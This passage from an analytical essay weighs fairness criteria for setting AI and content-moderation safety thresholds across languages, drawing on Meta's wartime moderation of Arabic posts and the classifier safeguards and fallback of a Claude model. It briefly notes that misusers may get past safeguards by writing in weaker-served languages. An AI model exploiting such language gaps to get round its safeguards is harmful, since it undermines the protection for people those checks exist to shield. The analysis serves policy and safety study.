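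To find out where the differences come from, the study borrows item response theory, a method that exam designers use to estimate the ability of candidates and the difficulty of questions at the same time. It models the chance of a safe answer as

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]).

Here θ is how safe the model is in general, and δ is how much safer or less safe it is in the given language. The prompt's difficulty in English is β, γ is the extra difficulty of the language as a whole, and τ is any difficulty left over for that prompt in that language. The factor α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones, and σ converts the result into a probability.

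The leftover term τ matters for security because a misuser cares about one request, not the average over hundreds. After allowing for each language's overall difficulty, 44% of the prompts compared were harder to handle safely in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili. The share was between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. A model that is least safe in English on average can therefore still be less safe in Javanese for a particular request.

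Some of these gaps come from faults in the test. One translator had turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", for example, and native speakers found noticeable problems in 11% of the translations they checked. Mistranslations like this produced some of the largest values of τ, although translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation overall. A model judge also rated 45 of the 315 prompts as mostly or entirely harmless, and refusing those is a false positive. The study had no separate set of harmless prompts, so we can't tell whether Grok is better at recognising harm in Bengali or just refuses more prompts of every kind.

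The security argument still holds despite these results, since it requires only that some language be weaker than others. But a company that assumed its weak point was Swahili could spend money on the wrong language, so it has to measure error rates, which takes large tests. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a safeguard has the same 10% error rate in ten languages, a test with 100 cases in each will still show an average gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and worst results by chance. They recommend reporting the error rate in the worst-served language with its margin of error. Detecting one language that is truly 10 points worse takes about 200 cases per language, and detecting a 5-point shortfall takes about 800. Even then, the result covers only the languages in the test, and an untested language could be weaker.

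### Are answers in small languages still less useful?

A common objection to the security argument has become much weaker. The objection was that a person who got past a safeguard in a low-resource language would gain little, because models are less capable in those languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page gives its current models' scores in 14 other languages on Global-MMLU, a test of general knowledge, as a percentage of each model's English score. The table below shows five of those languages, with the most capable model at the top.

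| Model | Spanish | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 96.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the four models, scores 13% lower in Yoruba than in English, but Fable 5.2 scores only 1.5% lower. The language barrier has almost disappeared in the model whose help would be most dangerous. This is somewhat uncertain because a knowledge test doesn't measure how well a model can guide someone through a long technical project in Yoruba, and the page doesn't cover thousands of smaller languages.

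Greater capability could also help safeguards understand more languages, but not reliably. When Sabadin and colleagues compared a small guard model with two larger ones, the larger ones were much better at recognising hate in nine languages but hardly better in Arabic or romanised Hindi.

### What equal recall costs

Most of the burden of equal recall would fall on innocent speakers of Language B. If the company lowers the threshold in B until recall reaches 75%, the false-positive rate there rises from 1% to 9.2%. In 100,000 messages, the safeguard catches 380 more harmful ones and wrongly flags about 8,150 more harmless ones. Sabadin and colleagues say that a company that raises sensitivity without the data to tell harm from ordinary speech silences more of the language's speakers.

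The change causes more than 21 wrongful flags for each extra harmful message caught, so it reduces total damage only if a miss is at least that many times as bad as a wrongful flag. Many people would accept that ratio for death threats but not for insults. If harmful messages were ten times rarer, at 0.1% of all messages, the ratio would be more than 200 to 1.

A supporter of equal recall can answer that a wrongful flag needn't do much harm. If posts stay up until a person has checked them, the speaker loses nothing and the company uses staff time. This is a good answer if the company is willing to hire enough reviewers. Moderators who sued Meta and its contractor in Kenya said they had to deal with each item in 50 to 55 seconds. At that speed, checking all the flags in 100,000 messages would take about 20 hours at B's original threshold and more than 130 at the lower one. The answer also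 works badly for chatbots, which have to respond at once, and for threats that people may act on before a reviewer reads them.

Another objection is that a company can equalise recall by weakening protection in the better-served language. If it raised the threshold in A until recall fell to 37%, the two languages would be equal, but the safeguard would miss 380 more harmful messages in A without catching any more in B. Wrongful flags in A would drop from 990 to about 40, so a company that wanted fewer complaints might find this attractive. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this levelling down and proposes setting a minimum rate for every group instead, so that a company gains nothing by lowering the rate for the better-served group. Few people who make the equal-protection argument would be satisfied by levelling down, which suggests that they want good protection for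 speakers of B and see equality as a way to get it.

The security argument also supports a minimum more than it supports equality. As long as some misusers stick to Language A, higher recall there catches more of them, even if recall in B is lower. A minimum recall of 60%, for example, would require a false-positive rate of about 4% in B instead of 9.2%. The argument would support equality only if every misuser could use every language equally well, because they would then all choose the one with the lowest recall, and extra recall in A would produce wrongful flags without stopping anyone.

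### Catastrophic misuse and everyday abuse

The security argument is strongest for rare, catastrophic misuse, such as an attempt to make a biological weapon. The few people who try are likely to be determined, the language of the request doesn't limit who gets hurt, and a single success could be a disaster. If one message in 100,000 is such a request, raising recall in B from 37% to 75% would cause more than 20,000 wrongful flags for each extra request caught. That tradeoff could be reasonable for preventing an epidemic, though it would be absurd for insults.

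AI companies already treat these risks separately from everyday abuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes additional safeguards for high-risk subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Safeguards of this kind have heavily burdened innocent users. The earlier Fable 5 refused nearly all cybersecurity and biology questions in tests by Vals AI, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a newsletter article from June 2026. That month, Anthropic decided to make some hidden safeguards visible to users. It warned that keeping them hard to get around would mean more false positives while it improved its classifiers, according to a statement quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

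A safeguard that blocks nearly every biology question has nearly equal recall in all the languages in which it can recognise the subject. Differences between languages can reappear when the company narrows the safeguard to allow harmless questions, as Anthropic did in August 2026, because the classifier then has to make finer distinctions. These differences are hard to check for because real attempts at misuse are too rare to measure recall on, and probably few people know both the science and, say, Yoruba well enough to write realistic tests.

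For everyday abuse, the case for equal recall rests almost entirely on what targets are owed. A lower threshold would protect some people and wrongly flag others, but both groups often belong to the same community, which may reasonably want a different balance from the one that suits English speakers. Most of the people BSR consulted in Myanmar in 2018 wanted Facebook to remove more. Speakers of another language who live under a government that jails its critics might care more about keeping their posts up, and a strict rule of equal recall would not allow that choice.

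## The case for equal false-positive rates

After an Israeli strike on the homes in Gaza where his family was sheltering, a Palestinian man posted a tribute to his dead mother. Meta removed the post, which used the vocabulary of martyrdom, under its policy on dangerous organisations. For years Meta had treated the Arabic word *shaheed*, usually translated as "martyr", as a strong sign of praise when it referred to people it had designated as dangerous, but Arabic speakers also use the word for civilians who die violently. In *The Platformicide of Palestine 2021–2025*, a report for the Palestinian digital-rights group 7amleh, Cristiano (2026) judged 12 of 17 cases involving the word unfair. He found no more such cases after Meta relaxed the rule in July 2024.

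Supporters of equal false-positive rates argue that innocent speakers shouldn't run a higher risk of losing a post because of the language they write in. For example, Meta's moderation of a word used in mourning would rarely have affected people mourning in English. The same complaint arises within English, where classifiers have over-flagged African American English.

The argument rests on free expression and non-discrimination. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a government that restricts speech must show that the restriction is necessary and proportionate, and it may not discriminate on grounds that include language. The covenant binds states, but Meta has voluntarily committed itself to human rights standards, and the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision (2023) applies these tests to the company. Free expression is a reason to keep wrongful flags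 rare in every language, and non-discrimination is a reason to make them no more common in Arabic than in Hebrew.

Precision can't capture this claim, because precision depends on what other people write. Suppose 10,000 messages arrive in each of two languages, with 1,000 harmful ones in the first and 10 in the second. In the first, the safeguard catches 900 harmful messages and wrongly flags 100 harmless ones, so 90% of its flags are correct. In the second, it catches 9 and wrongly flags 9, so only half are correct. A harmless message has a 1.1% chance of being flagged in the first language and a 0.09% chance in the second, but an auditor who looked at precision would worry about the second.

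### Meta's threshold changes in October 2023

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, comments on Instagram from Israel, Lebanon and the Palestinian territories rose at least fivefold, according to *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, Ynetnews' summary of a *Wall Street Journal* investigation. Meta's filter normally needed 80% certainty before acting on a hostile comment. *How Meta's platforms normalize anti-Palestinian racism* (Shtaya, 2023) reports that Meta lowered this threshold to 40% for Israel, Lebanon, Syria, Egypt and the Palestinian territories, and then to 25% for the Palestinian territories alone. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments*, by *Journal* reporters Purnell, Schechner and Horwitz (2023), describes the objections that followed on an internal forum for Muslim employees. Meta had publicly promised to apply its policies equally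 around the world.

Meta changed other systems in the same weeks, and accounts of the episode often run them together.

| System | Where the change applied | Change in threshold | Effect of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram comment filter, first change | Israel, Lebanon, Syria, Egypt, Palestinian territories | 80% to 40% | Removes the comment |
| Instagram comment filter, second change | Palestinian territories | 40% to 25% | Removes the comment |
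| Classifier for violent and graphic content | Israel and Gaza, all languages | Lowered by an undisclosed amount | Removes the post |
| Recommendation systems | Facebook, Instagram and Threads | Lowered by an undisclosed amount | Leaves the post up but stops recommending it |

Sources disagree about whether Meta applied the 25% threshold by region or by language. 7amleh's *Digital Suppression During War* (2023) says that Meta applied it to "Arabic/Palestinian content". The other accounts describe a regional setting, and Purnell, Schechner and Horwitz write that Meta turned up the filters again "but only there". The regional version is better supported. If it is right, Meta applied the 40% threshold to an Arabic comment from Cairo and the 25% threshold to an English comment from Ramallah. But most people in the Palestinian territories write in Arabic, so a regional rule would still have affected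 mainly Arabic speakers.

If the filter's percentages were accurate, between 60% and 75% of the comments it scored between 25% and 40% were harmless. Meta left such comments up when they came from Israel or Lebanon and removed them when they came from the Palestinian territories. By the formula in the first section, an 80% threshold suits someone who thinks a wrongful flag is four times as bad as a miss, while a 25% threshold suits someone who thinks a miss is three times as bad as a wrongful flag. Meta's tools had trouble with Palestinian Arabic, so the percentages may well have been inaccurate, and the share of harmless comments could have been higher or lower.

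According to Ynetnews, a Meta spokesperson told the *Journal* that more Palestinian comments broke the rules, so the company had to lower the threshold to match its results elsewhere. It isn't clear which results Meta meant, but it may have meant the amount of abuse that stayed visible. Suppose 4% of comments are abusive in one region and 2% in another. If the filter catches half of the abuse in the second region, 1% of all comments there are abusive and stay visible. To reach the same level in the first region, the filter has to catch three-quarters of the abuse, which requires a lower threshold and leads to more wrongful flags.

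Showing readers in both regions about the same amount of abuse is a real fairness goal. Supporters of equal false-positive rates would answer that a Palestinian who writes a harmless comment shouldn't lose it because other Palestinians wrote abusive ones.

In December 2023, the Oversight Board overturned two of Meta's wartime removals in expedited decisions. One removed post was a video of dead and injured people, including children, at or near Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza City. Meta's rules banned videos of visible internal organs. After the Board took the case, Meta admitted that it couldn't tell whether the video showed any, and that it should have kept the post up behind a warning screen even if it did. The other post, reviewed in Hostages Kidnapped From Israel, was a video of a hostage-taking during the Hamas attack. Wrongful removals therefore affected people documenting the suffering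 of Israelis as well as Palestinians.

The Oversight Board accepted that a crisis can justify temporary limits on speech. But it rejected erring towards removal for graphic posts that condemn or raise awareness of possible war crimes, partly because people near the fighting may need the information. Meta had stopped counting some automatic removals against users' accounts, which the Board thought helped but did not do enough to protect people sharing such information. As of 11 December, Meta had not restored the old thresholds.

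The user who posted the Al-Shifa video complained of bias against Palestinian suffering, and the Board reminded Meta that its enforcement must not discriminate. But the ruling rests on necessity and proportionality, and it neither reports error rates nor requires them to be equal. The Board again urged Meta to publish the number of automated removals under each policy and the share that human reviewers reverse.

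### Evidence on Arabic and Hebrew

Concern about unequal errors predates the 2023 war. At the Board's request, Meta commissioned the consultancy BSR to examine its moderation of Arabic and Hebrew content during the violence of May 2021. BSR reported in 2022 that Meta's systems automatically flagged Arabic content at a "significantly higher" rate than Hebrew content, even after allowing for the number of speakers. A 2024 *Guardian* article, archived by News Sniffer as *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents*, quotes BSR's conclusion that Meta's policies may have caused "unintentional bias" through greater over-enforcement of Arabic content.

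One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. Its policy on dangerous organisations also contributed. Palestinians were more likely to break it because Meta bans Hamas, which governs Gaza, and other groups to which some Palestinian politicians belong. According to a December 2023 Human Rights Watch report, BSR noted that violations of this policy carried especially steep penalties, so Palestinians faced harsher penalties whether enforcement was correct or mistaken.

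A higher flag rate could reflect more hostile posts rather than a higher false-positive rate. BSR's finding of over-enforcement bears more directly on fairness because it concerns mistakes.

Meta may not have been able to compare its false-positive rates in Hebrew and Arabic. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta struggles with content moderation specifically in Hebrew*, which excerpts the *Guardian* article, internal documents showed that Meta had no "policy precision" measure for Hebrew, although it tracked accuracy in Arabic. Meta replied that it checked accuracy in Hebrew in several ways, including with Hebrew-speaking reviewers. If "policy precision" means what its name suggests, measuring it in both languages still wouldn't show how often harmless posts get flagged.

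Outsiders have had to rely on complaints. Human Rights Watch documented 1,050 takedowns and other restrictions from October and November 2023, all but one of which affected peaceful support for Palestine. The posts came from more than 60 countries and most were in English, which suggests that a post's subject may have mattered as much as its language. But Human Rights Watch had publicly asked people to send in cases, and it warns that the mix may not reflect censorship as a whole.

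Cristiano's collection is larger, with 3,520 cases that users submitted to 7amleh between 2021 and 2025. The share in which Meta admitted wrongly removing content rose from 0.8% before 7 October 2023 to 23% afterwards. Cristiano attributes the increase in wrongful moderation partly to the lower recommendation threshold. The evidence for this is weak, because Meta may also have changed how carefully it answered 7amleh's appeals. The report also gives conflicting figures for the rate of restored cases, which rises from 24% to 30% in one passage and from 2.2% to 44.2% in another.

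Complaints alone can't establish a false-positive rate, because they leave out the harmless posts that stayed up. Cristiano concedes that the data can't show whether Palestinian content is more likely to suffer wrongful moderation than other content. To find out, someone would have to sample harmless posts in each language and count how many were flagged. Meta could do this, but Human Rights Watch found that the company published no error rates for its automation.

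The question became more pressing in autumn 2026, when Meta blamed errors in its systems for restrictions on Lula's campaign in Brazil, the No Kings coalition and a Senate candidate in Florida (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*).

### How equal treatment can produce unequal rates

The philosopher Robert Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that even a reliable measurement of unequal false-positive rates wouldn't prove unfairness. He imagines a teacher marking papers that deserve either an A or a B. In both sections of the course, a paper given a B has a 20% chance of having deserved an A, but one section has more strong papers than the other.

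| | Papers that deserve an A | Bs given | Wrong Bs | Share of A papers marked down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 10% |
| Section 2 | 10 | 20 | 4 | 40% |

Long considers Filbert, a student in Section 2 who deserved an A and got a B. Filbert complains that A students in his section were four times as likely to get the wrong grade as those in Section 1. He can still complain that his own grade was wrong, but Long argues that he has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, because the teacher would have marked his paper the same way there. Long concludes that a difference in error rates gives a group no complaint of unfairness if nobody in it has a reason to prefer being in the other group.

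Long then supposes that the teacher marks Section 1 more harshly, giving 12 Bs, 3 of them wrong. The false-positive rate there rises to 15%, still far below Section 2's 40%, but Filbert would now be better off in Section 2.

Brian Hedden makes a related argument in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), using an example in which people hold biased coins. An algorithm reads the bias written on each coin and predicts heads if heads is more likely than tails. It seems perfectly fair, yet its error rates can differ between two rooms of people. Suppose half the coins in the first room land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10%, while in the second room the figures are 60% and 40%. In each room, half of all tosses come up heads. But the algorithm wrongly predicts heads for 10% of the tosses that land tails in the first room and 40% in the second, because the second room's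 coins have biases closer to 50%.

Harmless posts can be borderline too. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of ordinary harmless posts and 10% of harmless war news, whatever the language. In a language where war news makes up 5% of harmless posts, the false-positive rate is

0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 0.98%.

In a language where it makes up 30%, the rate is

0.70 × 0.5% + 0.30 × 10% = 3.35%.

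Speakers of the second language lose more than three times as large a share of their harmless posts as speakers of the first, although the classifier treats each kind of post identically in both languages. A company could equalise the rates by raising the threshold in the second language. If wrongful flags there fell by the same proportion for both kinds of post, the classifier would flag about 2.9% of harmless war news in the second language and still flag 10% in the first. A reporter writing in the first language could then fairly object that the same story was more than three times as likely to be removed in that language as in the second.

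### Why a gap may still matter

Long's argument depends on the classifier treating the same case the same way in both groups. That is easier to establish for his examples than for language. He points out that COMPAS doesn't use race as an input, but a text classifier can't ignore language, because the words are its input. If it flags 10% of harmless war news in Arabic and 2% in Hebrew, an Arabic-speaking reporter does have a reason to want the treatment Hebrew speakers get.

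The fairest comparison would therefore use posts with the same content in each language. According to 7amleh, an editor at the news outlet 24FM said that it published the same reports in Arabic, English and Hebrew, and that only the Arabic versions faced restrictions. One editor's account can't establish a general pattern, but a larger test like this would distinguish unequal treatment from differences in subject matter.

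*People are not coins* (2022), a reply to Hedden by Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, adds that the label on a coin describes that coin, whereas most predictions about people draw on data about other people. A classifier's score for a new Arabic post depends partly on other people's Arabic posts in its training data, and on any mistakes annotators made in labelling them.

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that the accuracy of a score concerns what to believe about someone, while fairness usually concerns how to treat them. She focuses on the ratio of false positives to false negatives, and argues that a difference in this ratio between groups is a reason to suspect unfairness, though it doesn't make a system unfair by itself. Meta's 25% threshold would have pushed the ratio towards false positives in the Palestinian territories, so on Hellman's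 view Meta owed people there an explanation.

Long partly agrees, accepting that unequal false-positive rates can be a symptom of miscalibration or of some underlying inequality, and so a reason to scrutinise the system. Scrutiny can lead to repairs. After the case of the Brazilian breast cancer post, Meta improved how Instagram recognises breast cancer context. According to the Oversight Board, 2,500 posts that Meta would previously have removed went to human review in one 30-day period in 2023 because of the change.

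The harm to a community may also grow faster than the number of mistakes. In the war-news example, about nine in ten of the harmless posts lost in the second language are war news. Its speakers, who are living with a war or have relatives who are, lose information about it as well as their own posts. Hellman has argued elsewhere that people have a reason not to compound an earlier injustice, which would apply here if the war wronged these speakers. Long also allows that each false positive may do more damage in a community that suffers many of them.

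In Long's view, this greater damage could justify a higher threshold, because the threshold should depend on how bad each kind of error is for the people it affects. A company might therefore require more certainty before removing posts from a place where few journalists can work. The size of the adjustment would depend on that harm, and the false-positive rates might still be unequal afterwards.

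Long's argument doesn't easily justify Meta's 25% threshold either. He regards different thresholds for equally risky cases as unfair unless the harm from errors differs. Meta could say that a missed threat was more dangerous in the Palestinian territories than in Israel or Lebanon, but it instead cited the number of comments that broke its rules.

In the war-news example, both sides could accept improving the classifier. If it wrongly flagged 2% of harmless war news instead of 10%, the two languages' false-positive rates would fall to about 0.6% and 0.95%. The gap would shrink from more than threefold to less than twofold, and war news would still be treated the same in both languages.

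### When a safeguard is blind to a language

A safeguard that flags nothing in a language because it can't process it has a false-positive rate of zero there. Meta's moderation of Hebrew came close to this in 2021. Meta had no classifier for hostile speech in Hebrew, so automatic detection produced no wrongful flags but also caught no abuse. Palestinians targeted by abuse in Hebrew lacked the protection of automatic detection, while the Arabic classifier was wrongly flagging some of their own posts.

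By September 2023 Meta had told the Oversight Board that it had a working Hebrew classifier. But according to Shtaya, Meta admitted internally after 7 October that it wasn't using the classifier on Instagram comments because it had too little data. A company that cared only about equal false-positive rates could have achieved them by switching off the Arabic classifier too.

Partial failure to detect harm is harder to notice. In the first section's example, halving every score in a language reduced wrongful flags there, but the safeguard also caught less harm.

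Supporters of equal false-positive rates can also require a minimum recall, so that the criterion doesn't reward a classifier for missing violations. But a minimum of 60% would bring the false-positive rate in Language B to about 4%, as in the previous section, compared with 1% in Language A. The company could match the rates by wrongly flagging more people in A, but that would not help innocent speakers of B.

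A maximum false-positive rate for every language would remove the incentive to do this. If the company set the maximum at 2%, the safeguard would wrongly flag at most 2% of harmless messages in B and catch about 48% of harmful ones. Catching 60% at that limit would require a better classifier or more human review.

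## The case for equal user burden

Two people can each lose a harmless post to a wrongful flag and come off very differently. One gets the post back within an hour, while the other appeals to a reviewer who can't read the language and never gets it back. The false-positive rate counts one error for each of them. To equalise user burden, a company also has to count what the error costs:

burden = harmless uses per person × false-positive rate × cost of one wrongful flag.

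A company meets the criterion of equal user burden if an innocent user can expect the same burden from its safety thresholds over a given period in every language variety. The burden is the total across all of the user's activity, which can include posts, private messages and questions to a chatbot.

Suppose the safeguard has a false-positive rate of 1% in both Language A and Language B, so it wrongly removes 10 of every 1,000 harmless posts in each. Reviewers restore a wrongly removed post after one day in A and after six days in B. Speakers of A then lose 10 days of visibility per 1,000 harmless posts, and speakers of B lose 60.

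The company could close this gap by raising the threshold in B until the false-positive rate falls to 0.17%, but recall in B would drop from 37% to about 17%. If reviewers in B instead restored posts within a day, the gap would disappear and the safeguard would catch as much harm as before.

Faster review may cost less than it seems. If reviewers in B keep pace with new flags but stay six days behind, cutting the wait to one day adds no daily work once they clear the backlog. At 100,000 messages a day, B's safeguard raises about 1,360 flags, or roughly 20 hours of review at the pace that Meta's moderators in Kenya described. Clearing five days of backlog would take about 100 extra hours in total. A company with no reviewers who read B would have to spend far more.

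### What a wrongful flag costs

The cost depends on what happens after the flag, and most of the possible consequences can be worse in some languages than in others.

| Consequence | What an innocent user loses | Why it may cost more in some languages |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot refuses | The answer | There may be few other sources in the language |
| A weaker model answers | Some of the answer's quality | Weaker models can lose more accuracy outside English |
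| The user rewrites the message | Time, and perhaps the intended meaning | The classifier may react to ordinary words, which are hard to guess |
| The post waits for review | Visibility, often while the post still matters | Few reviewers may read the language |
| The user appeals | Time, sometimes for nothing | Perhaps no reviewer can read the post |
| The company bans the account | Contacts, audience and old posts | Wrongful flags pile up where appeals fail |

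The Global-MMLU scores in the section on equal recall give a rough idea of the second row. After a switch from Fable 5.2 to Opus 5.5, the share of the original score that a Yoruba speaker keeps is about 2% smaller than the share an English speaker keeps. After a switch to the much smaller Haiku 5.5, it would be about 12% smaller.

Appeals can differ far more. In wartime Ethiopia, Meta's contractor had moderators for only three languages. Speakers of other languages could presumably appeal, but their appeals may not have reached anyone able to judge them. Even when a language has reviewers, they may not see an appeal. Meta rejected the appeal over the Al-Shifa video without human review. Penalties also vary, and Palestinians were more exposed than most users to the steep ones under Meta's policy on dangerous organisations. These cases show that the burden of a flag can depend on a person's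 language or region, but not by how much. To measure that, a company would have to report how many wrongful flags users appeal in each language, how many of those appeals succeed and how long they take.

Bans are the main reason to count uses per person. Suppose a company bans anyone who gets five flags in a year, and an innocent user writes 200 posts. If no appeals succeed, the user has about a 5% chance of a ban at a false-positive rate of 1%, and a 37% chance at 2%. Doubling the error rate makes a ban seven times as likely, so assigning a fixed harm to each flag understates the burden on people who post a lot. This calculation assumes that flags are independent. If a classifier keeps misreading the same person's dialect, some users will face a much higher risk of a ban and others a lower one. A company can reduce this burden without changing the threshold, as Meta did in 2023 when it stopped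 counting some automatic removals against users' accounts.

### Precedents in lending

Nobody appears to have defended this exact criterion as a rule for setting safety thresholds across languages. In the closest work, researchers have asked how much effort fair decisions about loans and similar matters should require of the people they affect.

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) studies people who adapt to a decision rule, such as borrowers who open extra credit lines to improve their scores. A lender can respond by raising its cut-off, which makes the rule harder to game but also means that borrowers who would have repaid anyway must do more to qualify. The paper defines social burden as the minimum effort or expense that deserving people would need, on average, to get the decision they deserve. It proves that, under fairly general assumptions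 about the effort and expense of adapting, any accuracy the lender gains by accounting for gaming comes with a higher social burden.

The burden can be unequal even if deserving people in two groups look identical to the lender. If every change costs people in group B *k* times as much as people in group A, then

gap in burden = (*k* − 1) × burden on A.

In the example above, *k* is 6 and the burden on A is 10 days, so the gap is 50 days. This is only an analogy, because the burden in the theorem comes from adapting to the rule and the burden in the example comes from waiting, but the arithmetic is the same. In the theorem, the gap between groups never shrinks as the lender gets stricter, and it usually grows. Likewise, if a company tightened its safeguard until the false-positive rate was 2% in both A and B, the gap in burden would double to 100 days, even though the rates would still be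 equal.

Milli and colleagues also describe how language can put someone at a disadvantage, even apart from differences in the effort needed to improve a score. An employer may treat grammatical errors in a job application as a sign of carelessness, so a careful non-native speaker who makes them may look less qualified than an equally good native speaker. The non-native speaker then has to improve more to be accepted, and a stricter cut-off widens the gap here too. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) addresses this concern with a training constraint, which produced classifiers with a low gap in social burden in its experiments.

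A related idea is recourse, a person's ability to get a better decision next time. Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, measure it as the distance between a rejected person's features and the nearest set of features the classifier would accept. They imagine a bank that tells one rejected business owner to double their net worth and another to take a cheap course in managing money. Only the second owner can realistically follow the advice. They argue that people should be able to act to improve their circumstances, and that a system shouldn't offer one group token recourse while covertly discriminating against it. Letting users appeal in a language that no reviewer can read is a clear case of token recourse.

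Gupta and colleagues tested two ways of training classifiers to equalise average recourse between groups defined by sex, age or marital status, using data on credit and reoffending. On new data, the first method cut the gap by between 0% and 55%, with almost no loss of accuracy. The second, which works on models whose inner workings are hidden, cut it by between 14% and 100%, but accuracy fell by up to 7% in some tests. The results suggest that equalising recourse needn't reduce accuracy much. They are weaker evidence about languages, because the tests of the first method treated every change as equally hard to make, and unequal difficulty is the main problem when one group waits six times as long.

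Their measure would also have to change for moderation, because it averages over everyone the classifier rejects, including those it rejects correctly. Equalising that average would mean making it equally easy in every language for people who send threats to reword them, and no one is owed that. User burden, like social burden, counts only people who deserved a better result. It borrows from recourse the idea that people are owed a usable way to correct a mistake.

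### Claude Fable 5's fallback

Claude Fable 5 shows how much the consequence of a flag can matter. When Anthropic launched the model in June 2026, it made the classifiers cautious so that they would withstand attempts to get around them, the situation Milli and colleagues analysed. In its own apps, Anthropic sent flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, then its next most capable model. Anthropic called this "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

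According to Fable 5's system card, Anthropic's default was to block flagged requests sent through its programming interface and return a reason for the refusal, although developers could switch on the fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that most evaluators used this interface and, without the fallback, got no answer to a flagged request. So if speakers of one language mostly used Anthropic's app and speakers of another mostly used a local company's product without the fallback, their burdens would differ greatly even if the classifier treated both languages identically.

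Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes correct flags and counts sessions instead of messages, so it isn't a false-positive rate. It also doesn't show how unevenly the burden fell on users. A 5% rate could mean that everyone hits the safeguard in one session out of 20, or that one user in 20 hits it every time. Fable 5 was probably closer to the second case for anyone studying biology, since Anthropic initially blocked almost all biology queries. Some users also reported that sessions stopped mid-task, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (2026). Those users could lose an afternoon's work because of one flag.

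In the August 2026 update, Anthropic reduced the burden by rewriting the rules for what the biology classifier should block, describing harmless uses in detail, and then retraining the classifier. These changes produced the 85% drop in biology fallbacks across Anthropic's products. The drop helps users more in some products than in others. Harmless questions that used to trigger the classifier now get better answers where the fallback is on, and get answers for the first time where it is off.

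By then flagged requests were also going to Opus 5, which Anthropic describes as substantially stronger than Opus 4.8 in all areas. Users whose questions were still wrongly flagged therefore lost less than in June. Researchers gained less, because questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 4.8. The later Fable 5.1 raises fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, but Anthropic says its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

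Neither the launch post nor the August announcement gives fallback rates by language. The system card for Fable 5 reports a test of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, but it pools the results. In Anthropic's consumer app, the model refused 0.49% of the prompts. If each language had the same number of prompts, refusal rates of 0.1% in six languages and 2.8% in the seventh would give about the same average. Anthropic also ran this test with the fallback on, so a harmless question that Opus 4.8 answered presumably didn't count as a refusal. The results therefore can't show whether speakers of any language bore a heavier burden, and none of the seven is a low-resource African language.

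Fable 5's original system card, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, described hidden safeguards that would make the model less effective at helping users build frontier AI systems, through methods such as altering the prompt. The article objected that a model can't be trusted if it becomes less intelligent without notice. Anthropic soon made these safeguards visible, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". Users who see a notice can rephrase the question or look elsewhere. Without one, they may rely on a bad answer, and the company receives no complaint that would alert it to a false positive.

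### Objections to equal burden

**Burdens are hard to compare across people.** A day without a flood warning is much worse than a day without a holiday photo, but a measure based on days would count them equally. Measuring losses in money would understate the losses of people with little money, because they can't pay much to get a post back.

Milli and colleagues faced a similar problem with a sample of 301,536 American credit scores. They didn't know what it costs a borrower to raise a score by one point, so they tried a range of costs. The gap in burden between Black and white borrowers who repaid their loans depended heavily on the cost, but a stricter cut-off widened the gap in every case. A company could test its conclusions about languages the same way. If speakers of B wait longer, win fewer appeals and lose more accounts, they carry the heavier burden however the company weighs those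 losses. The weights matter only when the comparison is mixed, for example when B has faster reviews but harsher penalties.

**User burden doesn't count harm to victims.** In the opening example, raising the threshold in B would spare innocent speakers 50 days of lost visibility per 1,000 harmless posts, but the safeguard would catch less than half as many threats. Milli and colleagues' framework doesn't help much because it weighs the interests of the people a lender judges against the lender's own. In moderation, the targets of abuse also depend on the safeguard's accuracy.

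A supporter can reply that the company should settle how much protection targets need and then equalise burden by reducing the disruption each flag causes. Equal burden can coexist with equal recall because the equations that prevent recall, false-positive rates and precision from all being equal don't include that disruption. To catch 75% of harmful messages in B, the safeguard has to flag 92 of every 1,000 harmless posts. Speakers of B would still lose only 10 days in total if reviewers restored each post in about two and a half hours. If the minimum recall were 60%, reviewers could take six hours. The obstacle is the expense of such fast review in every language, which few companies would pay.

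Slow review can also harm the targets of abuse. The 1% false-positive rate in Language A suits someone who thinks a miss is about eight times as bad as a wrongful flag that lasts a day. If a six-day flag is six times as bad as a one-day flag, a miss in Language B is about 1.4 times as bad as a wrongful flag. By the formula in the first section, the company should then act in B only on messages with at least a 42% chance of being harmful, and it would catch about 13% of the harm. Faster review would justify a lower threshold, which would protect more people.

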